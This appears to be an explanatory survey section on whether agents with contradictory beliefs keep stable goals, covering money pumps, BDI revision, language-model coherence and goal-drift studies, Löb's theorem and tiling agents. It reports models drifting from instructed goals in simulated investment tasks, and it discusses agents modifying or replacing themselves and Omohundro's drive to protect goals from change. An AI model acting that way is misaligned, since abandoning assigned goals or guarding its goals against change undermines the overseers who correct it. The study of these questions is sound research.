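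Under a slightly different rule, the robot would do nothing. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention pairs an action with the result the agent wants from it. The rules allow an agent to intend only actions it believes it can carry out and results it does not believe are already true. An agent that believes every sentence meets the first condition for every action but fails the second for every result, so the rules do not allow it to intend anything.

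Contradictory beliefs can make an agent's goals contradictory too. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (Shapiro and Brewka, 2007), an agent's goals are whatever is true in every future that fits both its beliefs and the requests it has chosen to pursue. No future fits inconsistent beliefs, so every sentence counts as a goal, including "the parcel is in Leeds" and "the parcel is not in Leeds". The agent still has a record of the earlier requests and can recover its old goals from them once it repairs its beliefs.

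Both theories rule these cases out by requiring consistent beliefs. An agent can also avoid them by blocking explosion, either with a paraconsistent logic or by limiting which beliefs it combines.

### Conflicting subgoals

Even without explosion, a contradiction about how to reach a goal can still give an agent conflicting subgoals. *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal economic policy and government spending each lower unemployment, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Then someone he trusts convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected.

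If he keeps all four beliefs, he has a reason to pursue the liberal policy and a reason not to bother. He wants to be re-elected either way, so the conflict is only about the means. The conflict could still harm his chances, for example if he keeps starting the policy and abandoning it.

Boella and colleagues think a politician's goal of re-election can help him decide which belief to drop when the evidence does not. If he stops believing that a liberal policy lowers unemployment, he can still try to lower it by spending. If he stops believing that lower unemployment will get him re-elected, he has no plan left. He should drop the first belief, because spending may get him re-elected if lower unemployment does win elections, and he loses either way if it doesn't. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, which would be to believe that the liberal policy works because he would like it to.

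This argument leaves out the cost of the spending. He could also increase spending because it might help, without believing that it will, so the argument is a better reason for acting as if a belief were true than for holding it. But if agents did repair their beliefs this way, two agents with the same evidence but different goals could end up with different beliefs.

### Choices that change with the context

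Fragmentation, which lets different parts of an agent's beliefs guide it in different situations, can make its choices go round in a circle. Suppose a stallholder will sell either umbrellas or sunglasses at a festival on Saturday. Her earnings depend on the weather:

| Stock | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $100 | $20 |
| Sunglasses | $20 | $100 |

When she talks to farmers, she remembers their forecast and believes it will rain. When she talks about the festival, she remembers the organisers' forecast and believes it will stay dry. She would pay up to $80 to exchange sunglasses for umbrellas in the first situation, and up to $80 for the reverse exchange in the second.

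A wholesaler charges a vendor $5 to swap sunglasses for umbrellas or umbrellas for sunglasses. On Monday he chats about the harvest, and she pays to swap her sunglasses for umbrellas. On Tuesday he chats about the festival, and she pays to swap back. She now has the same sunglasses and $10 less, regardless of Saturday's weather. After ten such rounds she has lost $100, the most her stock could earn, even though her final goal throughout was to make money.

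This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable given the agent's preferences but together are certain to leave it worse off. Like a Dutch book, it fails if she takes her earlier trades into account, though a written record of them would help only if she consulted it in both situations. It also fails if the wholesaler cannot bring up the right subject, or if she predicts on Monday that she will change back on Tuesday.

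The stallholder's preferences are consistent at any one moment, but inconsistent beliefs can also produce preferences that form a cycle at a single time. Suppose a basketball coach wants the tallest player available, and believes that Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is taller than Cy and Cy is taller than Ann. If the coach recalls only one of these beliefs in each comparison, the coach prefers Ann to Bo, Bo to Cy and Cy to Ann. Starting with Bo, the coach would pay a dollar to exchange him for Ann, another to exchange Ann for Cy, and a third to get Bo back.

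### Does avoiding a sure loss require coherent preferences?

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent is open to this kind of loss if it violates any of the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these is *transitivity*, which rules out cycles like the coach's. A common objection is that a sensible agent would see the trades coming and refuse. Gustafsson's answer is a sequence of offers in which looking ahead does not help. For the coach, it would go like this:

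1. The coach can pay $1 to sign Ann immediately, or wait.
2. After waiting, the coach can sign Bo for nothing, or wait again.
3. After waiting again, the coach can sign either Cy or Ann for nothing.

The coach reasons backwards from the end. At the third stage, the coach would sign Cy, who seems taller than Ann. The choice at the second stage is therefore really between Bo and Cy, and the coach would sign Bo. That makes the first choice one between Ann for a dollar and Bo for nothing, and the coach pays the dollar for Ann, even though the coach could have signed her for nothing at the third stage.

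If an agent's preferences come from inconsistent beliefs, planning ahead may also help it notice the inconsistency. To reason through all three stages, the coach has to make all three comparisons in a row, and might then realize that the beliefs about height cannot all be true.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing options worse than others available to them. He mainly challenges the axiom of *completeness*, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. An exactly indifferent agent should prefer whichever option has a small bonus added to it, whereas an agent with a *preferential gap* between the options still has no preference after the bonus is added.

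Contradictory beliefs can create such gaps. Suppose the stallholder notices that the forecasts conflict and trusts neither. Umbrellas are better according to one and sunglasses according to the other, and an extra $5 does not help her decide. She might then swap her sunglasses for umbrellas and later pay $5 to swap back, without ever choosing something she considered worse than the alternative in front of her. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, she would refuse the second swap even without knowing whether it will rain, because she has already turned down the same sunglasses without the $5 loss.

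Gustafsson rules out this policy by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has turned down. Thornley doubts that advanced artificial agents would follow that rule. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell compare an agent with preferential gaps to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members could often all gain by agreeing in advance how to trade off their interests, and the committee would then act as if it had complete preferences. Sami Petersen replied the same year with a formal choice rule that lets an agent keep its gaps and still avoid these losses.

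Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid a sure loss without complete preferences. But the policy does not help the coach, who pays at the first stage before turning anything down, so the case for transitivity is stronger than the case for completeness. The policy also requires the agent to remember the options it has rejected and use that memory in every choice. A fragmented agent might not be able to do this, since what it turned down in one situation may not come to mind in another.

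### When the agent replaces its model of the world

An agent may define its goal in terms of a model of the world that it later gives up. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

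De Blanc tries to translate the goal by matching the states of the two models. A good match lets the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state from one model into the other, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the first model. Matched states should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see.

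In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best match that de Blanc's program found in ten runs, each end corresponds to the same end in the old model. The second and fourth squares correspond to the old second and third, and the middle square corresponds to each of those with probability of about one half. The agent therefore still aims for the right-hand end.

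Other goals would carry over less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third square from the left, the same match would assign a value of 1 to the fourth square and about 0.5 to the third, so its new goal would be to stand one step from the right-hand end. Both this and standing on the third square are reasonable readings of the old goal, and the agent's original instructions do not settle which is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones.

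A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor reports, because these mean the same thing in every model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, not the reports, which the agent might manipulate.

An agent could postpone the crisis by tolerating a contradiction and keeping the old model alongside the new one, using the new one for predictions and the old one to judge outcomes. This works as long as the old model is accurate enough about whatever the goal concerns, as Newtonian mechanics is for engineers designing bridges. So revising beliefs can threaten a goal even when the revision makes the agent consistent.

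### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Several formal theories describe how an agent's plans should change with its beliefs. In the theory of Grant and colleagues, a rational agent chooses the intentions with the greatest benefit, which is the value of the desires they satisfy minus the cost of the actions. When the agent learns something, it revises its beliefs by a method such as AGM, then chooses the best intentions given its new beliefs, changing as few of them as it can. Its desires and their values stay the same.

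In their main example, a traveller in Paris wants to reach London, have a good meal and not be hungry. His best plan is to take a taxi to the airport early, eat there and fly, which has a value of 1,100 and a cost of 590. Then a friend in London promises to take him to a fine restaurant. This new belief changes his best plan but not his goals. He can now take the bus, bring a takeaway and fly, which has the same value of 1,100 but costs only 540.

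This stability comes from Grant and colleagues' postulates. In an informal example earlier in the paper, the traveller learns that a colleague has left London and loses the desire to go there. The postulates don't permit this, because they treat every desire as if the agent had it for its own sake. In the theory, desires change only when the agent receives a new desire or an instruction that requires it to change its values, or when it removes a desire directly.

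Even if revising beliefs took only one step, checking whether an agent could have a better set of intentions would be NP-complete. In *GROVE*, Leask proposes that an agent with limited computation should consider only a sample of the ways it could carry out its plans.

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, add the timing of actions. Their agent must believe it can carry out all its intended actions together. A household robot with enough money for either food or cleaning equipment must not intend to buy both, even though it could buy either. If it learns that it can't afford food, it also has to drop its plan to cook. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can have odd results. If the robot could rob a bank between the two purchases, its intentions are compatible after all, and they may imply that it will rob the bank.

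In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) require a plan to have a high enough chance of success. For example, Theo has $5 and wants to go to a $5 concert. He has at least a 90% chance of getting in if he goes to the ticket office, and at most a 1% chance of receiving a free ticket if he stays at home. If he also wants to buy a $5 drink, he can do both only if the free ticket arrives. The two intentions are compatible if he accepts any chance above zero, but not if he requires more than 5%. If he learns that the band has become famous and the office has probably sold out, he may have to drop the concert too.

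When new information conflicts with old beliefs, all these theories require the agent to restore consistency before it adjusts its intentions. None of them describes how an agent should choose while the contradiction remains. They show how goals can stay fixed while beliefs change, but only for agents that can always restore consistency.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated the questions with each pair in reverse order. Then they sampled groups of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the basketball coach's.

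Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of groups of three options, but the largest models' preferences did so in less than 1%. A single scale of values also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and the largest models chose the option they valued most in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that the models resist such changes.

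In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that this test was too easy. They took outcomes from the same study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They kept 100 of these sets after people and another model checked them, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

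| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did not do best. The test is strict, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Its results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still respond erratically to small changes in one of them. Better models than GPT-5.4 existed by December 2026, and these scores may not apply to them.

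*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely did, but models that researchers had trained further on narrow tasks often did, sometimes taking incompatible positions on AI safety or on their own inner states. Narrow training can therefore make a coherent model less coherent.

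### Are the errors of larger models less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided a model's error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers scatter:

error = bias² + variance

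They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right one. It is different from incoherence in credences or preferences.

The models usually answered each question at least 30 times, on tasks that included science questions, programming and safety tests. The longer they reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up an equal or larger share of the larger models' errors, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't do this with real actions because it can't undo the first attempt.

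Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The evidence for this is limited, because the tasks had clear right answers and a larger model can make far fewer errors overall even if a larger share of them are scattered. They themselves expect bias, or consistent error, to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. Scattered errors also need not come from unstable goals, since a chess player who always wants to win can make a different blunder in every game.

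### Goal drift

Other studies measure goals more directly by giving an agent a goal and checking whether it keeps pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used client messages and news reports to push it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. Their drift score is the share of its budget the model invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

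When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the model that this was its only goal greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always returned to the original goal, even after 64 rounds.

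To find out why models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so conversation length was not the main cause. When they instead filled the history with meaningless replies from the model itself, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

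In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the main test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Some models correctly identified the goal but still failed to follow it. In one version, they invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

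An agent in this position has conflicting evidence about its goal, since its instructions give one goal and its apparent past behaviour suggests another. Contradictory beliefs about the goal could explain the results, but simple imitation would explain them equally well, and neither study measured what the models believed.

### Is there evidence that inconsistent beliefs make goals unstable?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested how contradictory beliefs affect preferences and goals. The closest is *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), which uses a game of twenty questions. The model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it, and the researchers look for signs that its choice has changed. They call this choice the model's "implicit goal" and represent it as probabilities over the possible objects. Because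 this definition makes the goal and the belief the same thing, the experiment cannot show whether instability in one causes instability in the other.

It is hard to tell from an agent's actions whether its beliefs or its goals are changing. Smolin and Wilder quote a view from Goldstein and Lederman (2025) that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Someone who saw the stallholder exchange her stock back and forth could conclude either that she keeps changing her mind about the weather, or that her belief about the weather is fixed and she keeps changing her mind about whether she wants to make money. Asking her what she believes would help only if her answers match the beliefs she acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests this match in language models separately from whether their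 stated probabilities are coherent, because an agent can act on the probabilities it states even when they are incoherent.

Researchers could adapt the investment test to study the question by giving some agents contradictory reports about which companies have low emissions and others consistent reports with the same number of errors, while leaving the goal unchanged. Agents with contradictory reports would probably buy more of the wrong shares, but that alone would be a mistake about how to achieve the goal. The researchers would then correct the reports. If the agents went back to buying low-emission shares, their goal would have survived the contradiction. If they kept buying the wrong shares more often than the agents given consistent reports, it might not have.

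## Whether an agent that tolerates contradictions would keep its goals when it modifies itself

An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds a better agent to replace itself, may be unable to undo the change. Its goals survive only if the new version pursues them. The agent usually can't check this by predicting what the new version will do, because if it could work out every move in advance, the new version would be no better at planning than the agent, so it has to trust the new version's reasoning.

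*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. An agent is reflectively stable if tiling holds for its whole way of reasoning and choosing.

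Tolerating contradictions could make an agent trust its successors too easily, since an agent that can prove anything can prove that any successor is safe. It might also help, because a theorem of logic makes it hard for a consistent agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as the Peano axioms. T can express statements about its own proofs by coding them as numbers. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Two theorems limit what T can prove about itself:

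- **Gödel's second theorem (1931):** if T is consistent, T does not prove that T is consistent.
- **Löb's theorem (1955):** if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts this for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for sentences that T proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add ¬φ to T as an axiom, and call the result T′.
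2. T′ proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. Since T contradicts ¬φ, T proves φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor very similar to itself. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building such an agent. For example, suppose the delivery robot with a parcel for Leeds takes an action only if T proves that the action will get the parcel there, and it is considering handing over to a faster robot that follows the same rule with the same T.

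1. From the new robot's program, the old one can prove that the new robot will take an action b only if T proves "b gets the parcel to Leeds".
2. To approve the handover, the old robot has to prove that whatever the new one does will get the parcel to Leeds.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs to prove, for every action b, that if T proves "b gets the parcel to Leeds", then b does.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about b only if T already proves that b gets the parcel to Leeds.
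5. If T is consistent, it proves no such thing about driving into the river. So the old robot cannot complete step 3, and it does not approve the handover.

The old robot could check each of the new one's possible actions, but then it would have to do all the planning itself. It could also start with an extra axiom, that whatever T proves is true. This lets it approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor lacks the extra axiom and so cannot approve another agent that uses T. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that whatever T and the axioms below it prove is true, can begin a chain of a hundred successors, but each would have one axiom fewer than the last and therefore a weaker logic.

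An agent with inconsistent axioms and unrestricted classical logic avoids this problem because it can prove every statement, including □φ → φ for every φ. Its proofs that a successor is safe are worthless, since it can prove the same of an unsafe successor.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, avoids the obstacle in a small case. A program must answer whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in the chain to accept the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors that it can prove will keep the chain going, it fails to accept itself, for the reason above. Payor instead calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts *has a proof* of being good in the same sense. A program that accepts the chocolate and exactly the successors it can prove good then qualifies,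 because any successor it has proved good trivially has such a proof.

The program has not shown that its proofs are correct. An outsider who trusts T can conclude that every program in the chain will accept the chocolate, but if T is inconsistent, the program will also accept a successor that refuses it. Payor describes the fix as brittle. For instance, the program rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

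### Troll Bridge

An agent's doubt about its own consistency can distort other choices too. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes an example based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. But if the agent's axioms are inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses, and the payoff is −10.

The agent tries to prove what payoff each action would give it, then takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Its axioms are consistent, so it could cross safely. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

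1. Suppose the agent has proved C, and suppose it crosses anyway.
2. Given its program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
3. Running the program is enough to verify that it crosses, so the axioms prove that as well. They therefore prove both that the payoff is −10 and that it is 10 or 0, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
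5. So if the agent has proved C, then C is true. The argument up to this point uses nothing beyond the agent's own axioms, so the axioms prove □C → C.
6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove C. The agent finds the proof and wades.

An agent that insists on proof can reasonably wade instead of crossing the bridge, since it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. But it also becomes certain that the bridge would blow up, which is odd. Demski objected that it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. A commenter defended the agent by arguing that it would have to prove that crossing was safe before it crossed, and that only an inconsistent agent could prove that. Demski replied that one shouldn't judge a chess move by first assuming that anyone who makes it is insane. A player who did this might reject a good move only because they expected to reject it.

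The mistake is clearer in a second version, where the agent weighs risks by maximising its expected payoff. It has credence 0 in anything its axioms refute. If it ever has credence 0 that it will cross, it crosses. This rule stops it from proving in advance what it will do. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule. A similar argument leads the agent to expect an explosion if it crosses. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely.

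Demski says, without giving the argument, that an agent using logical induction might cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop on the day it finds the proof. An agent that learns only from rewards, and never reasons about proofs, can keep crossing if it expects a good result from the start. Demski doesn't think such situations are common and uses the example mainly to test theories of how agents should reason about actions they might not take.

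The result depends on what the troll punishes. If the troll blew up the bridge under any agent that could prove a contradiction, an agent that tolerates a contradiction in its beliefs would be right to wade instead. If the troll blew it up only under agents that could prove everything, an agent whose logic doesn't let it prove everything from a contradiction could cross safely.

### Trusting one's own proofs in a paraconsistent logic

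Löb's theorem assumes classical logic, so an agent might avoid it by using a logic that tolerates contradictions. *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* (2015), an early draft posted on a research forum by the user IAFF-User-4, proposes this. It bases arithmetic on LP, a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false, and calls the result PA\*. For every sentence φ, PA\* proves that if PA\* proves φ, then φ is true. If Löb's theorem held in PA\*, PA\* would therefore prove every sentence. The draft states that PA\* does not prove every sentence, so Löb's theorem must fail there.

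A self-referential sentence shows where the classical argument fails. Let q be "the moon is made of cheese", and let g be the sentence "either this sentence is not provable, or q". In symbols, g is ¬□g ∨ q.

1. Self-trust gives □g → g, which in LP is another way of writing ¬□g ∨ g.
2. Replace the last g with what it stands for. The result is ¬□g ∨ ¬□g ∨ q, which reduces to ¬□g ∨ q. This is g itself, so the theory has proved g.
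3. Since the theory has proved g, it can also prove □g.
4. From □g and ¬□g ∨ q, disjunctive syllogism gives q.

A classical agent that trusted its own proofs in this way would therefore believe that the moon is made of cheese. LP blocks step 4 by treating □g as both true and false, so the agent accepts both that it has proved g and that it has not.

In the discussion of the draft, the author was unsure which step of Löb's proof fails, and suggested that the failure might involve the conditional or the existence of self-referential sentences like g. In the derivation above, losing disjunctive syllogism is enough to make the proof fail. Another participant asked about using the stronger conditional that restores modus ponens to LP. The author thought this would probably work, but it seems not to. If both g and the statement of self-trust use that conditional, all four steps are valid, and the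 theory again proves everything.

This makes it hard for the agent to use its self-trust. The delivery robot has to combine "the new robot takes b only if T proves that b works" with "if T proves that b works, then b works". In LP, these two conditionals do not always imply "if the new robot takes b, then b works", because "T proves that b works" might be both true and false. The author replied to a related worry that almost everything of interest in PA\* is free of contradictions. If so, the robot could reason classically about parcels and routes, and be careful only with sentences like g. It would still need a rule for telling the two kinds of sentence apart. Minimally inconsistent LP offers one, but it takes a great deal of computation.

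Commenters on the draft raised three other problems.

**An agent may prove that an action will work and still be wrong.** Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but each day it may leave the job to the next day's version of itself if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. If it could freely assume that whatever it or its later versions prove is true, it would reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. It would conclude that the button will be pressed either way, and leave the job until tomorrow. Every later version would do the same, and nobody would ever press the button. Logicians call this the *procrastination paradox*.

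One commenter asked whether PA\* offers any more assurance than a theory that adds the axiom "this theory is consistent" to the Peano axioms. By Gödel's theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so a classical agent using it could prove that any action works. PA\* is better in that it doesn't prove every sentence. But this is much weaker than a guarantee that actions chosen using PA\* will succeed, and the author did not offer a stronger guarantee.

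The draft's agent takes an action once it proves that the action achieves its goal. Its program doesn't require it to check whether it can also prove that the action does not achieve the goal, so it may act even when it can prove both.

**A stricter rule is hard to express.** It would require the agent to prove both that the action leads to the goal and that it does not lead to failure. A commenter suspected that this would be hard to formalise, because it amounts to requiring that the action achieve the goal "consistently". The author liked the rule and thought it was enough that "the action achieves the goal" be true and not also false. But in LP, a proof of ¬x does not rule out a proof of x, so the agent could satisfy the rule and still be able to prove that the action leads to failure.

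A paraconsistent agent might do better to spend as long searching for a proof of failure as for a proof of success, and act only if it found no proof of failure. A parent would then have to trust that its successor had searched for long enough, because the successor's proofs don't establish this. So the paraconsistent agent can assert that its successor's conclusions are true, but this does not rule out that they are also false.

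### Uncertainty instead of contradiction

An agent could also give up certainty about its own proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because the probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

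Small doubts can add up over many generations. If each successor has a 0.1% chance of losing the goal, the chance that the goal survives a thousand generations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring the chance of failure to shrink fast enough that the total stays small. If it starts at 0.1% and halves with each generation, the total chance of failure never reaches 0.2%, no matter how many generations there are. Payor answered that this doesn't explain why anyone should trust the probabilities.

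Logical inductors offer part of an answer, because in the long run their prices match the prices they expect to assign later. A logical inductor also learns to expect that its axioms will produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute, although it never becomes certain that they are consistent. This expectation is based on experience, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

These guarantees concern beliefs in the long run, but self-modification is an action an agent may take only once. If a logical inductor replaced itself while its prices were still absurd, there might be no later version with better prices to undo the change.

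Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents that choose actions using logical induction. Such an agent learns to prefer its own choices to those of a simpler program, but only over a fixed number of steps, and only if it can work out the program's actions in advance. The result therefore does not cover a successor that plans as well as the agent does. It also requires the agent to judge well what would happen if it had behaved differently in the past, which is a strong assumption because an agent gets no feedback about rewrites it never tries.

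### The tiling theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport

Demski and colleagues prove a more general result for *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent using UDT asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. If p is the agent's original probability distribution and u is its utility, then on observing o it chooses

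the action a that maximises Eₚ(u | "on observing o, I do a").

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a disposition to pay had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. The UDT agent therefore has no reason to modify itself before the toss, unlike an agent that would refuse after seeing heads.

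The version above, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, and it can still have reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, though someone tells it when it is making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability r, the expected payoff is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red when r is above two thirds. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for every situation at once, so it presses green both times. UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, but this is not very informative, since an agent that has already settled every future choice doesn't need to trust its later selves.

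The main theorem therefore concerns UDT 1.0. It states that the agent never *strictly* prefers an action that modifies itself to the best action that does not, given five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes what the agent does in exactly one other situation and cannot force further modifications. |
| Fairness | Modifying itself is worth the same as only pretending to and then doing what the modification would have forced. |
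| Faith in its own choices | The agent expects "whichever action turns out to be best" to do at least as well as the best action it could specify now. |
| Coordination | The agent is certain that the best action in the other situation, taken alone, is also best in combination with its best action in this one. |
| Knowledge of its procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the other situation, though it need not know what it will do. |

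Fairness means that the world responds only to what the agent does. A world that punished agents for being written in C++ and not in Python would give them a reason to change that had nothing to do with the quality of their decisions. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and taking the forced action later anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of an action now, without self-modification, and an action later.
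3. By faith in its own choices, the agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later action open, as "whichever is best in combination".
4. By coordination, that is the action UDT 1.0 would choose later.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it gains nothing by modifying itself to make sure.

The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, so it can trust its own procedure in a way the Löbian agent could not. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is demanding, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent, in which case nothing prevents it from modifying itself for no reason. And the theorem covers only rewrites that are tiny compared with replacing a whole program.

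An agent with fragmented beliefs doesn't meet the assumptions, because it has no single distribution p. The stallholder, for example, expects rain when she talks to farmers and dry weather when she talks about the festival. On Monday, after chatting about the harvest, she expects to earn $100 from her umbrellas. She also expects that swapping them for sunglasses on Tuesday would cost $5 and bring in only $20, so she would pay up to $85 to stop herself from swapping. On Tuesday, expecting dry weather, she would want to undo that decision. So an agent whose beliefs vary with context can have a strong reason to modify itself even though its final goal, here making money, stays the same.

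*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), an unsigned draft, tries to weaken the theorem's idealisations, which it describes as a coherent prior and logical omniscience. It first shows that if the agent's trust in its own choices is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better to it, because the proof relies only once on that trust being accurate. The draft then argues that for an agent that learns in the way Oesterheld and colleagues describe, the average error shrinks to zero, given further conditions on how its choices in different situations are related. Even if this is right, rare large errors could still occur, and one might be enough for the agent to replace itself with something worse.

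### Would the agent repair itself?

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a self-improving AI would tend to make itself more rational, because conflicting choices leave it worse off by its own standards. It would also tend to protect its utility function from change, a tendency Nick Bostrom called *goal-content integrity* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, an agent that wants parcels to reach Leeds can expect more of them to get there if its future self still wants that. On this view, the agent would treat contradictory beliefs as a fault and fix them to serve the goals it already has.

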